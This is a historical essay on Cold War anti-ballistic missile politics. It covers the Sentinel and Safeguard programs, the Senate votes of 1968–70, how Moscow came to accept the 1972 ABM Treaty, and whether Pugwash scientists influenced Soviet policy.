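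Spinardi (2010) writes in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* that Johnson overruled McNamara in 1967 because he feared that Republicans would accuse him of allowing an "ABM gap" in the 1968 election. Johnson probably forced the timing, but the compromise, a light system, was close to what McNamara had already drafted. In June 1967 China exploded a hydrogen bomb, and McNamara failed to persuade Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that defenses needed limits. Rostow (1967) reported in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that by 2 August McNamara had a draft of the speech announcing the light system.

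McNamara gave the speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. Halperin, who co-wrote *Strategy and Arms Control*, calls it the most puzzling event in the decision. McNamara spent the first fourteen pages arguing that the arms race had made neither country safer. He said a heavy American missile defense system would push the Soviets to "cancel out our defensive advantage" (quoted in University of Toronto, *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*, 1967). He then announced a light system, soon named Sentinel, and said that an agreement with Moscow was no less urgent. Some people took the announcement as a bargaining move. Time's *Defense: The Missing Card* reports that an expert at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, said the United States had lacked a card to play and now had one.

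The Army then chose sites that undercut McNamara's explanation. Spartan's long range meant that the bases did not have to be near cities, yet eight of the first ten areas on the Army's list were. The most likely reason is that these sites would make it easy to expand the system later into a defense against the Soviet Union, an option that several Pentagon officials and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, told a secret session of the Senate in October 1968 that he considered Sentinel "the foundation stone" of such a defense.

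In March 1968 Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, physicists who had advised the government on weapons, argued in *Scientific American* that cheap decoys and well-chosen tactics, which even China could use, could defeat Sentinel. Their article helped persuade scientists but had little effect on the Senate. That June an attempt to delay Sentinel's funding for a year failed by 34 votes to 52, according to Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469* (1968).

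Residents near the proposed sites had more effect. In November 1968 physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory told Chicago's newspapers that the Army was considering nuclear missile sites in the western suburbs. In Westchester, one of those suburbs, nearly 400 people came to a meeting about a proposed site at the town dump, and all but about 25 voted against it. In Reading, Massachusetts, more than 2,000 people turned out to question the Army. The scientists had stressed the risk of an accidental explosion, though they knew it was remote. Some were disappointed that the public was far more interested in this risk than in the arms race.

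### Safeguard and the Senate

On 6 February 1969 Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, halted the Sentinel missile defense program. He later called it "potentially provocative", conceding that the Soviets could have thought it was meant to protect the United States from retaliation after an American surprise attack. At a National Security Council meeting in March, recorded in Foreign Relations of the United States, Nixon asked whether even a heavy system would fail to protect against a surprise attack. Laird's deputy, David Packard, answered that it would protect "only a little".

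On 14 March Nixon announced Safeguard, which would have up to twelve sites, most of them away from cities. The first two would protect Minuteman fields in North Dakota and Montana, and the full system would also protect the population against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch. Spinardi finds only a slight technical difference between Safeguard and Sentinel. Kissinger had warned Nixon that supporters of the new plan disagreed about its purpose. Some wanted to protect missiles and thought a heavier defense of cities would start a costly arms race. Others saw the plan as the first step toward that heavier defense.

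Four days before the announcement, a White House adviser estimated that the Senate would reject the plan by 58 votes to 42. The Armed Services Committee approved it in June by 10 votes to 7, and the full Senate took it up in August. The table also lists the main votes from the years before and after.

| Date | Proposal | For–against |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 1968 | Delay ABM funds until July 1969 | 34–52 |
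| 6 August 1969 | Stop all work on Safeguard, including research (first Smith amendment) | 11–89 |
| 6 August 1969 | Stop all work on Safeguard but allow research on other systems (second Smith amendment) | 50–50 |
| 6 August 1969 | Allow research but bar deployment (Cooper–Hart amendment) | 49–51 |
| 7 August 1969 | Let the program continue but buy no operational missiles (McIntyre amendment) | 27–70 |
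| 12 August 1970 | Remove $322.2 million for additional sites | 47–52 |

Senator Margaret Chase Smith's second amendment against Safeguard failed when the Senate split 50–50, by Voteview's count, because an amendment needs a majority. Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* pointed this out that month. Vice President Spiro Agnew's vote only made it 50–51, though many accounts credit him with saving Safeguard by breaking the tie. Smith would not vote for any Safeguard money, even for research, so the other opponents could not count on her for Cooper–Hart. At the last minute, they asked her to write something they could all support. One more vote would have carried the amendment, although the House, which strongly favored Safeguard, would still have had to agree.

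### The case for building it

The strongest figures in favor of missile defense came from McNamara himself. He estimated that even after the Soviet Union had added 650 missiles, defending 50 cities would reduce American deaths in a Soviet first strike from 100 million to 75 million. McNamara did not consider this a meaningful reduction. Yet the whole program, including improved air defenses and fallout shelters, was estimated to cost at least $20 billion, or about $800 for each life saved. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that a full system might save 50 to 80 million people, according to Time's *The ABM*. Both estimates assumed that the equipment would work well, and McNamara's also assumed that the Soviets would add no more than 650 missiles.

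Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, attacked the idea of deterrence behind McNamara's policy. He thought a government should prefer saving its own citizens to killing the enemy's, and that two countries with good defenses could safely cut their missiles. His moral argument was serious, and its critics never fully answered it. The practical difficulty was the transition, because a country that builds its defenses faster than its rival looks, for a time, as if it is preparing to strike first.

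Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, defended Safeguard on narrower grounds. He told the Senate in 1969 that accurate Soviet missiles with several warheads might soon destroy about 95 percent of the Minuteman force. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon analyst who opposed Safeguard, had estimated that a quarter would survive. Wohlstetter's figure was close to McNamara's worst case, in which about 90 of 1,000 missiles survived, and a professional society of operations researchers later judged his analysis better than Rathjens's. His arithmetic was probably right. But American submarines would have survived such an attack, and he probably expected the threat too soon, since the Soviet Union did not test MIRVs until 1973.

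### Did the debate create the demand for limits?

The timing suggests that the Chicago protests against missile defense did not prompt arms talks. Johnson's proposed freeze of 1964 would have covered defensive missiles, McNamara proposed talks on limiting missile defenses in 1966, and the two governments had agreed to negotiate by July 1968, four months before the protests made headlines. The suburban protesters mostly wanted the Army to build its missile sites elsewhere. Some politicians did connect missile defense with arms talks, as *Humphrey Opposes Deployment of Sentinel Anti-Ballistic Missile System and Urges Arms Negotiations* (1969) shows, but Hubert Humphrey had already lost the presidential election by then.

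The debate influenced what the United States was willing to give up. Senators who had deferred to the Pentagon for years began to hear from outside scientists, and support for delaying or stopping the antiballistic missile (ABM) system rose from 34 votes in 1968 to about 50 in 1969, though an election had changed the Senate's membership in between. In 1970 the Armed Services Committee refused to fund four sites meant mainly for defense against China. Defense Secretary Laird testified in 1972 that he had accepted the ABM Treaty after concluding that Congress would never authorize the full system. Domestic opposition therefore contributed to the treaty by making a low limit on missile defenses much easier for Nixon to accept.

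### Was Safeguard a bargaining chip?

Nixon and Kissinger told Congress that funding Safeguard would give them something to trade for limits on Soviet offensive missiles. After the signing, Deputy Defense Secretary Kenneth Rush called the system a "catalyst" for the agreement, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. Rush had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because Soviet negotiators worried about Safeguard and Washington could withhold the separate agreement on defenses that they wanted. If the Senate had ended the program in 1969, the United States would have had much less leverage.

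The record of 1970 makes the administration's version harder to accept. In April the American delegation offered to limit each side to defending its capital, possibly because the White House expected a refusal that would help it get more money from Congress. The Soviets were interested in this limit, which was much lower than Safeguard's supporters wanted. Burr describes Laird's worry that the news might leak and damage Safeguard in the Senate. Yet that summer a White House aide showed wavering senators a telegram from Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, claiming that expanding Safeguard was essential to the talks. The attempt to remove the money for more sites failed 47 to 52 in the Voteview count.

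Any leverage Safeguard provided gained Washington little, since the Interim Agreement largely ratified the existing balance. In return, Washington mostly gave up sites that Congress had not funded and probably would not have. Kissinger privately admitted that he had "no military rationale" for including defenses of missile fields in the American proposals.

The search for leverage may even have delayed the first agreement. Moscow strongly reaffirmed its support for capital-only defenses in August 1970, almost two years before the signing. If Washington had settled for that, the superpowers might have signed a missile defense treaty in 1970 or 1971, although it would not have limited their offensive missiles.

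## How Moscow came to accept limits on missile defense, 1967 to 1972

In 1970 the Soviet government favored limiting missile defenses to capitals, but a few years earlier it had treated missile defense as plainly good. Yuri Nazarkin, a Soviet diplomat who later headed his country's delegation at the strategic arms talks that ended in 1991, describes the Soviet concept in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral."

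William Foster, the director of ACDA, challenged this view over lunch with Dobrynin on 16 January 1964. According to Dobrynin's memoirs, which Nazarkin quotes, Foster argued that both countries could do without a large ABM system, which would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Five days later Johnson proposed his freeze, which would have covered defensive missiles. Foster made the same case to another Soviet representative that summer, according to Nazarkin's memoir *Об СНВ. Об Африке. О жизни* (2024). The Soviet reaction was negative.

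### The system around Moscow

By then the Soviet Union had started work on an ABM system for Moscow, but the project was already in trouble. Podvig (2004) traces its history in *Противоракетная оборона как фактор стратегических взаимоотношений СССР/России и США*, a dissertation on missile defense and relations between Moscow and Washington. Soviet officials almost never debated such weapons in public, so Podvig infers what they believed from the projects they funded.

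In 1963 they preferred a grander scheme called Taran. Its designer, Vladimir Chelomei, whom Khrushchev trusted, wanted to defend most of the country by using ICBMs as interceptors. His engineers soon realized they could not steer an ICBM accurately enough in the last moments before interception. The government dropped Taran almost as soon as Khrushchev fell in October 1964.

That left the Moscow system, known as A-35. The 1964 design had sixteen firing complexes around the city, each with eight launchers. Each complex needed two salvos to destroy one missile, so the system could stop 16 warheads at most. The air defense forces wanted far more, and in 1965 the system's chief designer, Grigory Kisunko, offered them Aurora, which would have covered the European part of the country first and the Asian part later. It would have stopped up to 300 warheads, but the United States would soon have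 1,710 long-range missiles. To pick out the decoys, the defenders would have set off a nuclear explosion among the incoming objects and watched on radar how each reacted.

### Kosygin in London and at Glassboro

Kosygin gave the fullest early statement of the Soviet position during his visit to London in February 1967. The British let an American diplomat take notes from their record of the talks, and those notes became the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). When Foreign Secretary George Brown asked for a halt to missile defenses, Kosygin called the idea "obscurantism and misanthropy". He understood Johnson and McNamara to be saying that offensive weapons were better value for money, and he asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way".

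Kosygin was not firmly committed to missile defense. He said that his government had made no final decision and that he did not want to develop ABM systems, because they were very costly. He also said he fully understood how one side's defenses could lead the other to build more missiles. But he thought the remedy was to get rid of nuclear weapons. If governments gave up only the defenses, he argued, they would spend the savings on more missiles.

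Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro on 23 and 25 June. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* collects the remarks made there about missile defense. On the first morning, Kosygin told Johnson that the root of the trouble was the growth of offensive weapons "beyond reason". At lunch, McNamara urged him to accept limits on both offensive and defensive arms. Kosygin, whom the National Security Archive (2021) describes as "bemused", answered as if McNamara had mentioned only defensive arms. He said he would agree if McNamara would consider "the entire complex of the arms race". McNamara replied that he had proposed exactly that.

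They seemed to agree, but the misunderstanding continued. That afternoon Kosygin said he was still shocked by the speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper. Two days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he complained that the American proposals seemed to extend to "defensive systems only". (Read's digest has "weapons systems only", which obscures the complaint.) Johnson denied it and asked twice when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin replied that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first.

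Kosygin's complaint was about three months out of date. The American offer of January 1967 had covered only missile defenses, but Johnson had added offensive weapons in March, after Moscow asked for them. In an August letter published by the National Security Archive (1967), Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson reported that Dobrynin thought it a mistake to have had McNamara speak before so many people. Dobrynin had found McNamara much more convincing in private, and the lunch had broken up before McNamara finished. Dobrynin also said that a diplomat had trouble arguing for an agreement when its opponents could raise technical points he could not dispute. Thompson took these opponents to be the Soviet military and concluded that the Soviet government had been debating the question at length.

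Historians often treat Glassboro as proof that Moscow was set on defending the whole country. Podvig disagrees, because the government had not yet decided to build such a defense. He thinks Kosygin was repeating a general position in favor of cutting offensive weapons, and that Soviet leaders had not considered how defenses might affect the number of missiles. The London record supports his point about Kosygin's position but not his point about Soviet leaders, since Kosygin had described that effect four months earlier. Misunderstanding the American offer may also have suited a government that was still undecided.

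Soviet officials were losing patience with their own designers that same June, and at a meeting they criticized the Moscow team for missing its deadlines. In September, the month McNamara announced Sentinel, a government commission rejected Aurora and two rival radar designs because none of them could reliably distinguish warheads from decoys. But many of the engineers and officers involved saw the rejection as a chance to start again on a large scale. In May 1968 the government put Kisunko in charge of designing a national defense.

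### From offense first to defense only

In June 1968, according to the State Department, Kosygin finally agreed to talks on both offensive and defensive weapons. In 1969 the Politburo created a commission to supervise the talks. Insiders called it the "Big Five", and the interagency group that did its detailed work was the "Five". Savel'yev and Detinov, who wrote the first inside account of this system, worked in it from 1969.

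When SALT I opened that November, the Soviet delegation said it could accept unlimited missile defenses, limited ones or none at all. It cared more about counting the American bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers. Podvig takes this as a sign that Moscow had little interest in missile defense. But American documents edited by Burr show that the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, was already worried that missile defenses were destabilizing. Both could be true, because Semenov held this view before many of his colleagues did. According to Podvig, many members of the Five first encountered the argument when they reviewed the results of the opening round.

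Between the first two rounds, in the winter of 1969–70, the Soviet government reviewed missile defense again. All the chief designers in the field took part, along with officers, industrial managers and members of the Academy of Sciences. They concluded that a defense of the whole country was impossible and supported work only on a system that could stop a single missile. When the United States suggested limiting defenses to the two capitals in April 1970, the Soviet delegation was interested at once.

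On 1 December 1970, in Helsinki, Semenov went further and proposed taking missile defense out of the larger negotiation to "reach a separate agreement on it in the immediate future". The next day, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Packard) to President Nixon*, Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard told Nixon that the United States could not consider this because it would be giving up its system "without any corresponding Soviet concession". Washington's official aim was still a single agreement covering both missile defense and offensive weapons. In January 1971 Kissinger privately offered Dobrynin a separate treaty on missile defense, coupled with a freeze on new ICBM construction, and in February the Politburo agreed in principle to combine a treaty with a freeze on some offensive weapons. Garrity and Mahan add in *Nixon and Arms Control* that the Politburo would still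 have preferred the treaty alone.

| Date | What Washington wanted to limit | What Moscow wanted to limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1964 | Defenses (Foster), then both (Johnson) | Neither on these terms |
| January 1967 | Defenses | Mainly offensive weapons |
| June 1967 | Both | Both, but only after progress on Vietnam and the Middle East |
| June 1968 | Both | Both |
| November 1969 | Both | Mainly offensive weapons, including American bombers based near Soviet territory |
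| December 1970 | Both, in a single agreement | Defenses first, offensive weapons later |
| February 1971 | Both, in linked agreements | Defenses alone if possible, both if necessary |

Russian diplomats give a simpler account. Roland Timerbaev, quoted by Nazarkin, recalled that the United States mainly wanted to limit missile defenses and the Soviet Union wanted to limit offensive weapons, until they compromised in May 1971. He thought the reason for these priorities was obvious, since the Soviet Union was making progress in missile defense while the United States had a huge lead in offensive weapons.

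Timerbaev's account fits early 1967, and it fits the Soviet side in November 1969 fairly well, but it leaves out the later reversal. By December 1970 Moscow was asking for a treaty on defenses alone, and Washington was refusing to sign one without limits on offensive missiles. Timerbaev's own reasoning, that each side wanted to limit the weapons in which it feared the other's lead, explains the change. In 1967 the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles, but by the end of 1970 it led in ICBMs and was still building, so a freeze would have stopped a Soviet program. The United States, meanwhile, had plans for up to twelve Safeguard missile-defense sites.

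### Why Moscow changed its mind

Technical failure explains much of Moscow's willingness to accept limits. After the United States began to deploy MIRVs in 1970, a Soviet assessment found that the first firing complexes could not protect Moscow from even one missile. When tests of the system's first stage ended in March 1971, the industry wanted the armed forces to adopt it, but they refused. As a compromise, the military took over the system without formally adopting it, and in June the government limited it to eight complexes, each meant to stop one missile. Podvig writes that crews never put live interceptors on the launchers and used dummies instead. CIA analysts knew much less, but in August 1970 they too attributed the cutbacks around Moscow to Soviet recognition that an attacker could overwhelm the system.

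The Soviet position in the talks fits this account. Soviet engineers were working on a successor, A-135, with radars 300 and 600 kilometers from Moscow. The treaty required the whole system to be within 150 kilometers of the city. Podvig finds no Soviet attempt to change the terms to save the original design, and the designers had to rework it after the signing.

If there was still hope of a national missile defense until the winter of 1969–70, Moscow would probably not have signed a ban on one before then. Losing that hope may well have been necessary for an agreement, which helps to explain why Johnson's appeals in 1967 led nowhere. The evidence is not conclusive, because the Soviet government had never committed to a national system and no one offered Kosygin finished treaty terms to refuse.

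But a government that has lost faith in its own weapon can stop building it without a treaty. Moscow asked for a treaty, and the obvious gain was a limit on the American system. Burr's documents record Soviet concern about Safeguard. In March 1971, when the Americans proposed four sites for themselves and one for the Soviet Union, Petr Pleshakov, a deputy minister from the Soviet radio industry, questioned them sharply and asked why they would not limit defenses to the capitals. Soviet missile designers had also taken American defenses seriously for years. In 1965 they began work on devices to help the heavy R-36 missile get past those defenses, and they had the devices in service by 1967.

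Those devices might have made Safeguard less frightening, and Moscow could also have waited for Congress to cut the program. Still, Soviet planners had good reason to worry that Safeguard might grow, since its radars could have supported a much larger system. Fear of the American program therefore explains Moscow's wish for a treaty better than the failure of the Soviet program does. The two explanations are compatible, because the Soviet Union could give up a defense it could not build in return for limits on one that the Americans might manage to build.

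As far as the record shows, cost mattered less than whether the defense would work. Kosygin complained about the cost in London, and at Glassboro he said that many people came to him for construction and development money. Soviet leaders noted Aurora's high price in their 1965 review but ordered more work on it anyway. The later reviews that rejected national defense did so mainly because of decoys and massed attacks. The government was spending so much on missiles that it might have found the money for a system that worked.

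Another explanation is a change in Soviet war plans. A country with a strategy of preemption tries to strike first when it believes an attack is coming, so its defenses have to deal only with the enemy missiles that survive. If it relies on assured retaliation instead, it worries about whether its own surviving missiles will get through the enemy's defenses. A government that moved from the first strategy to the second would see less value in its own defenses and more danger in the enemy's. This matches the Soviet change of position, but the change in strategy is hard to date closely enough to say which came first. New weapons may also have driven both changes, since a large force in hardened silos makes it easier to wait rather than strike first.

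The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1972 exercise in which officers told Soviet leaders that an American strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. A general who was there recalled some two decades later that Brezhnev "trembled" when the officers asked him to push a button, and that he checked that it was only an exercise. The general's account is good evidence that Brezhnev dreaded nuclear war, but weak evidence about Soviet strategy.

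Brezhnev's wish for an agreement probably came too late to explain the change on missile defense. He emerged as the leading figure in Moscow at the Party Congress of March and April 1971, months after Semenov's proposal. His wish may better explain the next concession, Moscow's readiness by early May to pair a treaty on defenses with some restraint on ICBMs. That pairing was the basis of the compromise announced later that month. At a reception in early May, two Soviet delegates spoke privately to Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, and stressed how important it was to reach a first agreement that year. (One delegate, "Timberalv" in the transcript in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, is almost certainly Timerbaev.)

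### A principle or a weapon that did not work

The ABM Treaty left both populations open to retaliation, and Americans have argued ever since about whether Soviet leaders accepted this as a principle. Garthoff came to believe that they had accepted mutual deterrence. The historian Richard Pipes argued in 1977 that Soviet commanders still expected to fight and win a nuclear war. David Holloway took a position between the two. He held that Soviet leaders recognized they could not escape mutual vulnerability for the time being, and kept preparing for war under that condition.

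According to Burr, the Soviet side itself proposed that the treaty explicitly ban national missile defenses, and the Americans readily agreed. When the United States raised the possibility of banning ABM systems altogether, the Soviets responded neutrally, and Podvig thinks a ban might have been possible if Washington had pursued it. A government that still believed strongly in the morality of defense would hardly have behaved this way. But by then Moscow's own experts had told it that a national defense was out of reach, so it gave up very little by proposing to ban one.

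Soviet leaders also kept looking for a better missile defense. One of the treaty's agreed statements said that if either side created defenses based on "other physical principles", the two governments would discuss how to limit them. The arms control scholar Alexei Arbatov writes in the Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present* that Moscow insisted on this statement because engineers at the Sary-Shagan test range in Kazakhstan were developing a powerful fixed laser that they hoped could replace interceptors. He adds that the head of the project, which later failed, had relatives near the top of the Soviet leadership.

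The Americans were doing much the same. In August 1971 Nixon told his delegation to seek a ban on deploying such systems but not to restrict research on fixed land-based lasers. He forbade detailed discussion of the subject in case it drew attention to American interest. Hedging of this kind is no better evidence that Moscow rejected mutual vulnerability than that Washington did.

Later Soviet conduct also makes it hard to believe that the treaty reflected a change in Moscow's convictions about missile defense. In the 1980s Moscow fiercely defended the treaty against President Ronald Reagan's plan for defenses in space, which would have given the United States an advantage. Podvig (2000) recounts in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* that Mikhail Gorbachev said in October 1991 he was ready to discuss American proposals for limited defenses that would have violated the treaty. Three months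 later Boris Yeltsin offered to build and run a global defense jointly with the United States. The Soviet and Russian governments opposed missile defense when it threatened their ability to retaliate, and became more open to it when they hoped to take part in it.

Holloway's reading therefore seems the best of the three. The Soviet leaders accepted vulnerability because they could find no way out of it, and they wanted to keep the Americans from finding one first. That was enough to make a treaty possible, since both governments had to believe only that a race to escape vulnerability would probably fail, not that vulnerability was desirable.

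## Pugwash and the scientists' private talks

Soviet leaders may have heard the case against missile defense from their own scientists as well as from American officials. From 1964 a few Americans who had advised their government on weapons made that case privately to members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and several scholars think these conversations changed Soviet policy. The claim has four steps:

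1. American scientists concluded that missile defenses would speed up the arms race and make crises more dangerous.
2. They persuaded some of their Soviet colleagues.
3. Those colleagues told the Soviet leaders.
4. The leaders agreed to limit missile defenses because of what they had heard.

The evidence gets thinner with each step.

### The conferences and the study group

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein and nine other scientists, that urged scientists to meet and discuss the danger of the hydrogen bomb. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had an estate. They came as individuals, not as government representatives (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*). The meetings became regular, and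 by 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one (Kraft and Sachse 2020, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*). Attendance was by invitation only, and where they could, the organizers chose some Western scientists with official connections, partly so that ideas could reach governments quietly.

The conferences were too big for detailed work. At the 1960 conference in Moscow, participants suggested a smaller Soviet-American study group on arms control. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, argues that the scientists needed this kind of forum to have any political effect. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side from 1962 until the project ended in 1975.

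The group had no official standing, but its members were close to their governments. Jerome Wiesner had been Kennedy's science adviser, and Jack Ruina had run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. Kissinger, who attended in 1967 as a Harvard professor and White House consultant, became national security adviser just over a year later. On the Soviet side, Mikhail Millionshchikov was a vice president of the Academy of Sciences, and Lev Artsimovich ran the country's fusion program. Joseph Rotblat, Pugwash's longtime secretary general, called Millionshchikov "a very powerful figure" in Russian Peace and Democracy's interview *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (1994). He also pointed out that the Academy was partly responsible for military research.

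Soviet scientists also had less freedom than the Americans. Their government decided who could attend and, especially in the early years, tried to use the conferences to promote its foreign policy. A Soviet delegate who disagreed too openly with official positions risked losing his place.

### The argument of 1964

American scientists could work out the case against missile defense without Pugwash. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, lists Wiesner, Doty, Kissinger, Schelling and Halperin among members of a Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control around 1960. Pugwash let them take the argument to Soviet colleagues who would otherwise have had to follow it in American journals.

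They first did so at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, Ruina and Carl Kaysen, who had been Bundy's deputy at the White House, had written a paper on the dangers of defending cities against missiles. Gell-Mann, in *Meeting Millionshchikov*, recalled that they gave it to the Soviet delegation before anyone else, as a courtesy, and met them for breakfast the next morning. In the Web of Stories recording he described most of the Soviet scientists as "pretty much afraid to open their mouths", and contrasted them with the delegation's leader, Millionshchikov.

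Millionshchikov seems to have been very skeptical at first. The main study of these contacts, political scientist Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, cites two American scientists who met him again later that year, after further informal talks, and found him more sympathetic. This is the best evidence that the Americans changed an important Soviet scientist's mind, although accounts of his views differ.

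Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, goes further, writing that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov "helped bring their government around". His source is a footnote in a 1984 book chapter by Raymond Garthoff, who had been on the American delegation at SALT. Garthoff was unusually well informed, but he was describing events inside the Soviet government as an outsider.

### Three days in Moscow

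The study group's meeting in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967 is much better documented. Soviet permission to meet was slow to come because of the Vietnam War, and a Soviet colleague told the Americans that it had finally come "from the top". Doty opened the meeting by regretting that the two sides had been out of close contact for three years. The Americans therefore had few chances to change Soviet minds in person between 1964 and 1967.

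*U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the confidential American record, includes Millionshchikov's account of 1964. He remembered Ruina arguing for a ban on defenses. The Soviet scientists had not thought the idea worth analyzing, because they assumed no one could ban defenses without also dealing with offensive weapons. He said that after the destruction of the Second World War, such a ban was a proposal "we could not put to our own public". He now welcomed his American colleagues' new willingness to discuss both kinds of weapon together.

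Other Soviet participants reacted similarly. The historian Vladimir Khvostov and the radio engineer Aleksandr Shchukin both thought the American position was new, and Shchukin also found it hopeful. But the American offer had included offensive weapons since March, as Kosygin had heard at the Glassboro summit. Either these well-connected academicians had not heard this, or they found it useful to treat the offer as new. If they had not heard, the meeting helped clear up a misunderstanding that had remained after the summit.

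The Soviet scientists had also changed their position. Their agenda now included ways of "reducing" missile defenses and keeping them "thin", a subject they had refused to consider in 1964. But they had not adopted the American theory. Shchukin repeated at length that improving defenses was moral at any level of armament, and he denied that missile defenses had caused the United States to develop MIRVs. Anatoly Blagonravov, a rocket specialist, accepted that defenses might affect the number of offensive missiles but thought engineers would keep improving the missiles anyway.

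Artsimovich said very little about missile defense. When Doty asked how anyone could keep such a system thin, Artsimovich replied that the Soviets did not distinguish between thin and thick systems, and that those who had invented the distinction should have thought about it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that he helped to convert his government, although he may have been careful because several Soviet observers, including government officials, were listening from the back of the room without taking part.

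Evangelista treats their presence as a sign that the government was following the scientists' discussions. He also describes a disagreement within the Soviet delegation at a Pugwash conference earlier in 1967, probably the annual one, which Pugwash (1967) had scheduled for 3–8 September in Ronneby, Sweden. A leading scientist argued for limits on missile defense, a military official argued against them, and political leaders learned of the dispute. American arguments may not have been the scientist's only reason for supporting limits, since a Soviet commission rejected the Aurora plan that September.

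The Moscow discussion covered much of what the official negotiators later argued about. Wiesner thought the only practical way to limit offensive weapons was to count launchers, even though a missile with several warheads would then count the same as a missile with one. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained about American aircraft at bases around the Soviet Union. The group drew up eleven questions for further study, including what the two sides could limit without inspections and whether to treat the defense of missile sites separately from the defense of cities. Two participants later dealt with these questions officially, Kissinger in the White House and Shchukin as a member of the Soviet delegation at SALT.

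### Did the scientists tell the leadership?

Evangelista argues that scientists could have unusual influence in the Soviet system because the few men who made the decisions respected them, and scientists had privileged access to these men. American scientists, by contrast, had to compete with many other groups for their government's attention. Millionshchikov and his colleagues either knew members of the Soviet leadership or worked under people who did. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, gave the American visitors lunch during the December meeting, and he is known to have argued for a strategy of deterrence at an important Soviet meeting on offensive forces. One of the Soviet regulars at Pugwash was a KGB agent who could have reported directly to the leaders.

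These connections gave the scientists opportunities to advise the leadership. There is hardly any direct evidence that they used them to argue against missile defense, and none that such advice changed Brezhnev's mind. In Russian Peace and Democracy's interview notes, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), Evangelista said he had worked in the Soviet archives but found less than one might hope. Soviet secrecy may explain part of the gap, since advice given by telephone or at dinner would leave no trace.

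But two pieces of evidence count against the idea that the scientists had been lobbying the leadership for years. The first is Millionshchikov's statement, on the last day of the Moscow meeting, that it would be premature to take the Americans' questions to the government. If he recommended this to a Soviet leader, he said, he would be "examined as if he were a student", and he did not want to face questions he could not answer. With officials sitting behind him, he may have been playing down his contacts, and he may have raised the matter later. Still, he does not sound like someone who had been making the case to the Kremlin since 1964.

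Podvig also found that the argument was new to many members of the Five after the opening round of SALT. Even if scientists had persuaded the top leaders by then, many of the officials who did the detailed work had not heard the argument.

Nothing comparable connects Millionshchikov or Artsimovich to Brezhnev, whereas a Soviet scientist's access to the leadership in the 1980s is well documented. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes how the physicist Evgeny Velikhov accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became his close adviser. With Gorbachev's backing, Velikhov borrowed a nuclear-armed cruiser for a day in 1989 so that American and Soviet scientists could test radiation detectors on it.

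#### The Soviet assessment of 1972

The most direct Soviet claim that Pugwash had influenced policy appears in a draft memorandum to the governing body of the Academy, dated 24 September 1972, four months after the Moscow summit. Evangelista found it among Millionshchikov's papers. It credits Pugwash with examining many proposals, several of which governments later used to work out treaties. Millionshchikov listed six agreements that he thought had resulted, including the ABM Treaty, SALT I and the 1963 test ban.

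The memorandum shows that a senior Soviet participant believed, or at least wanted the Academy to believe, that the talks had mattered. He had an interest in saying so, because he was reporting on fifteen years of his own movement's work. We also can't tell from a list of treaties who persuaded whom. In December 1967 his colleague, the geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov, had complained that no government had carried out a single Pugwash proposal. The partial test ban was already four years old, but Vinogradov had wanted a complete ban and did not count it.

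Pugwash (1964) had already claimed in its newsletter that there was "little doubt" its discussions had inspired Gromyko's 1962 proposal to let each superpower keep a small deterrent during disarmament. Its evidence was a close match between ideas at the conferences and at the official talks, but this could equally mean that the scientists were discussing what diplomats had already proposed.

### Would Moscow have agreed anyway?

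The scientists may have taken the American argument to the leadership, but it also reached Moscow through Foster, who raised it with Dobrynin in the month of the Udaipur conference, and later through McNamara. Kirill Novikov, who ran the Foreign Ministry's division for international organizations from 1964, was among the first in the ministry to take a serious interest in limiting missile defenses. Timerbaev, who worked under him, traces that interest to Novikov's understanding of how hard such systems were to design (*On Libya, Antimissile Defense, as Well as Other Autobiographical Events*, 2023).

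Evangelista argues that none of the other explanations is enough. He thinks some Soviet officials were still optimistic about missile defense when the talks began. If so, the high cost and Brezhnev's wish for an agreement would not have made the leaders give up a promising weapon. They would have needed a reason to think that defenses were dangerous even if they worked. Soviet officials used the language of stability in public and in private, which fits his account, but they may have used it simply because the Americans wanted to hear it.

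If Soviet experts had already given up on a national defense, the leaders could limit it and lose almost nothing, whatever they thought of the theory. A later case study tested Evangelista's account one claim at a time and found the two possibilities about equally likely. It found strong evidence that the Americans had changed the Soviet participants' views, but only weak evidence that those participants then changed their government's policy.

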